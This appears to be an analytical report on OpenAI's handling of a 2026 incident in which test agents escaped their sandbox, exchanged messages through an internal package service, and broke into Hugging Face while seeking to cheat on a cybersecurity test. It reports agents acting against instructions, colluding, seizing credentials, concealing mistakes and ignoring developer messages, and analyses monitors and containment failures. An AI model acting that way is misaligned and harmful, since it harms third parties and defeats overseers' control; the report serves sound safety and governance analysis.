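Monitoring lowers risk only if someone acts on the findings. Handling an incident takes roughly six steps, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to some version of each.

- *Detect.* A monitoring system, an employee, a user or a journalist notices something wrong.
- *Escalate.* Staff decide whether it is a safety incident, rate how serious it is and tell the right teams.
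- *Contain.* Responders stop the harm from spreading, for example by ending a test or cutting off a network.
- *Investigate.* They establish the cause, the scope and the damage.
- *Correct.* The company removes the cause, so that the same thing doesn't happen again.
- *Disclose.* The company works out whether a law or a voluntary promise requires a report, and tells the people affected.

The detailed rules are in a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which OpenAI had in place before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

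### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of copies of its models as agents on ExploitGym, a test that asks a model to attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on the test. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

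According to a technical report by OpenAI, one earlier sign came in May, when agents left their first message on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

| Date | Sign | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
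| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and agents turned out to have administrator control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | Rebuilt the service, revoked credentials and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The public | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Security staff | Stopped the tests, and linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

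The agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost their access on 13 July. Someone at OpenAI had seen the message board more than six weeks before the attack, and responders had traced an alert to the board two weeks before the attack. OpenAI had opened a formal security incident by 5 July, six days before the attack.

OpenAI also discovered the attack partly by luck. The alert on 19 July came from a separate intrusion, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own research systems. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

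### Why the July repair did not hold

The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or what the messages meant. They treated the problem as a compromised service. They removed the shared credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to Artifactory's developer.

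That was competent security work, but it did not remove the agents' reasons for misbehaving. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The internal model had also trained during weeks when an earlier version of the board was open. When the tests restarted, agents from that model faced the same tasks and were back on the internet within a day.

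Restarting so soon resembles the decision at Texas City to start up a unit despite reports of faulty instruments. In a review before the restart, OpenAI might have asked why agents that should have been working alone had cooperated. It would have been more likely to ask if the review included the people who saw the board in May and June.

OpenAI also had a suitable monitor that it wasn't using on these tests. AiNews described a system that read the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. It had caught every case that employees reported, and others they had missed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had improved those monitors using lessons from the incident.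 But even a weaker monitor would have had tens of thousands of messages to flag.

### Which commitments applied

| Commitment | What it required | Did it apply to these tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, High level | Adequate safeguards before release | No, because the tests were not a release |
| Preparedness Framework, Critical level | Adequate safeguards during development too | Only if OpenAI judged the model to be Critical |
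| Frontier Governance Framework, risk tiers | Acceptable risk before deployment | Barely, since the framework covers internal use only "in some cases" |
| Frontier Governance Framework, security | Models run in a sealed environment with restricted outbound access | Yes, but the seal failed |
| AI Safety Incident Response Plan | Staff assess, rate and escalate incidents | Yes |

The threshold rules gave little protection because a company needs test results before it can say which threshold a model has reached. To get those results, OpenAI switched off some safeguards. A new model may therefore have the least protection when the company knows least about it. One remedy is to contain the model as if it had reached the highest threshold it plausibly could, until the tests are finished.

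The agents' conduct fits parts of OpenAI's description of a Critical model. Without human direction, they found unknown flaws and broke into well-defended systems. But they did so by pooling their discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no single agent could have. A threshold that describes one model can fail to cover what hundreds of copies can do together. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI saying it now needs an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

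The incident procedures applied, and staff seem to have followed at least some of them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders investigated it and made a decision. But OpenAI's public description of the plan doesn't name any behaviour that requires staff to stop a test, so a responder could assess the alert and let the test continue without breaking the promise.

Staff could also raise concerns directly. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) has a category for AI safety and urges people to report early. Such a channel helps only if whoever notices something odd recognises it as a safety problem. In May, a few stray messages may have looked more like a software fault.

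Legal reporting duties were no better suited to this kind of event. After OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki as a message board, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". Europe's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The wiki case fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Hugging Face attack is closer to a security breach, but its known damage was far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats as severe.

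### A fault in the model, the security or the management

There is good evidence that the model was at fault. Some agents carried on after noting in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. Others saw the same messages and refused to join in, so the situation did not force the attack. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the internal model had rewarded agents for exploring systems they were not supposed to touch, and that the agents explored such systems more as training went on.

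*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts argue basic controls could have prevented many incidents of this kind. OpenAI replies that it had tested the sealed environment, and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. That is a fair defence of the environment, but a weaker defence of running the tests without the monitors or giving thousands of agents the same credentials.

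Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, emphasise the missed chances since May. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report shows little self-reflection about its decisions and safety culture. OpenAI does concede that weak escalation contributed and that it should have responded faster to some early signs. In late August it was still reviewing how its working practices had shaped its decisions.

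All three explanations are partly right, but they suggest different remedies. Better management could have prevented this attack, even with the same model and flawed environment, by stopping the tests on 27 June or keeping them stopped after 5 July. It would not have changed the model, which might have escaped from a later test. Instructions can change behaviour a good deal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the system prompt and software it uses for customers made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task.

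The decisions also look worse in hindsight than they probably did at the time. A cybersecurity test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so an alert during one is easy to dismiss. For the same reason, on-call staff need a rule for distinguishing attacks on the assigned target from those on anything else.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the incident. They spent six days at the company and answered seven questions, all about the models, the test and what the agents did. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the events of May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could explain in detail why agents joined the attack, but had no mandate to judge why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI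 also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, although CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's lawyers.

The investigators' first visit lasted two days, and they initially had about 285 agent transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300.

METR's investigators, as usual, took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text notes. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some choices in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. The investigation was also limited by its reliance on GPT-5.6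 Sol to read most of the transcripts, since copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

METR wants future investigators to have enough access to find the root cause. According to The Decoder, they would search a model's training data for similar incidents and ideally retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would help explain the model's behaviour, but someone would also have to interview the on-call staff and read their messages to explain the management failures.

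### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and announced changes to nearly every step of its response.

| Step | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitors read the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests | Safeguard, if someone acts on the alerts |
| Escalate | Set triggers for escalation, according to severity, and named teams that must respond | Procedure |
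| Contain | Staff pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | If-then commitment |
| Contain | Tools to halt every test of a given type at once | Safeguard, in development |
| Correct | Artifactory removed from the research environment, with stronger isolation | Safeguard |
| Correct | Training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible | Safeguard, in development |
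| Restart | Clear rules on who can approve it | Procedure |

Central incident response is meant to close the gap between the people who saw the message board and the people who handled the outage. Under the new protocol, safety, security and alignment staff share one process, which will specify who can stop a run, isolate a system or notify a victim. This change is procedural, but it is more promising than a general commitment to communicate better because it addresses a failure that happened.

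The 30-minute rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June. Responders considered whether the activity was serious enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, the decision would have depended on whether the alert was false, and they had already established that it was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so a person or system would first have had to give a network scan that rating.

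OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. A pause could therefore come an hour after the finding. In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers, so an hour would have been fast enough to limit the damage. An hour may be too slow for a faster model, which is a good reason for OpenAI's longer-term plan to shut down severe cases automatically.

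A tool for stopping everything at once would also have helped with the clean-up. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found another version still running and shut it down.

### Public disclosure

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, a day after making the connection. That was quick, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role private. OpenAI was slower to disclose the German wiki incident, where no victim had come forward. It confirmed the incident in September, and The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

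On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary reporting framework and described six more incidents. Models had concealed mistakes, searched for other people's credentials, uploaded files to public websites without permission and passed messages between training environments that should have been separate. One model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident happened in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company observed in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice the earliest one.

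Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and an employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI then assigns the case to one of three tracks.

| Track | Target for public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

The slowest track is generally for complex cases that involve other companies, so OpenAI would have no fixed deadline for reporting an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It may publish an early notice in such cases, but doesn't have to. There are good reasons to withhold technical details until a flaw is fixed, but a short notice without them would rarely create the same danger, and it could have a deadline.

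Faster publication would not have prevented the July attack, because a public report within six business days of 5 July would have appeared by 13 July, when the attack was ending. Publication is more useful to other developers, who can look for the same behaviour in their own models.

Other developers have reason to look for similar incidents. Wijk and colleagues note reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. They also cite METR's May review of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which found that agents given hard tasks often broke constraints and acted deceptively. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, a lapse similar to OpenAI's monitoring gap. These disclosures can't be used to compare incident rates, because each company chooses what to look for and what to publish.

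### Whether incidents have become rarer

There is no evidence yet that OpenAI's changes have reduced the number of incidents. The six cases from September became known after the company started looking harder, which raises the count even if behaviour is improving. The same may be true of the unauthorised behaviour that led to the second training pause later that month.

A low incident count would also be hard to interpret. Commenting on other OpenAI disclosures, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that most of the models that escaped their test environments did so to report that they had finished a task. If others escaped for reasons they did not announce, nobody would have known to count them.

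OpenAI's best evidence so far comes from replaying the July incident with its newer safeguards. Its automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tried. The reviewer therefore makes an exact repeat less likely, but the replay is weaker evidence about other kinds of escape, particularly by a model that has learned to hide its reasoning.

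The time staff take to stop an activity after someone first notices a sign of it would be a better measure than the number of incidents, because closer monitoring should shorten it. In the Hugging Face incident, this took about eight weeks, from late May to 20 July. OpenAI could publish this figure for every incident.
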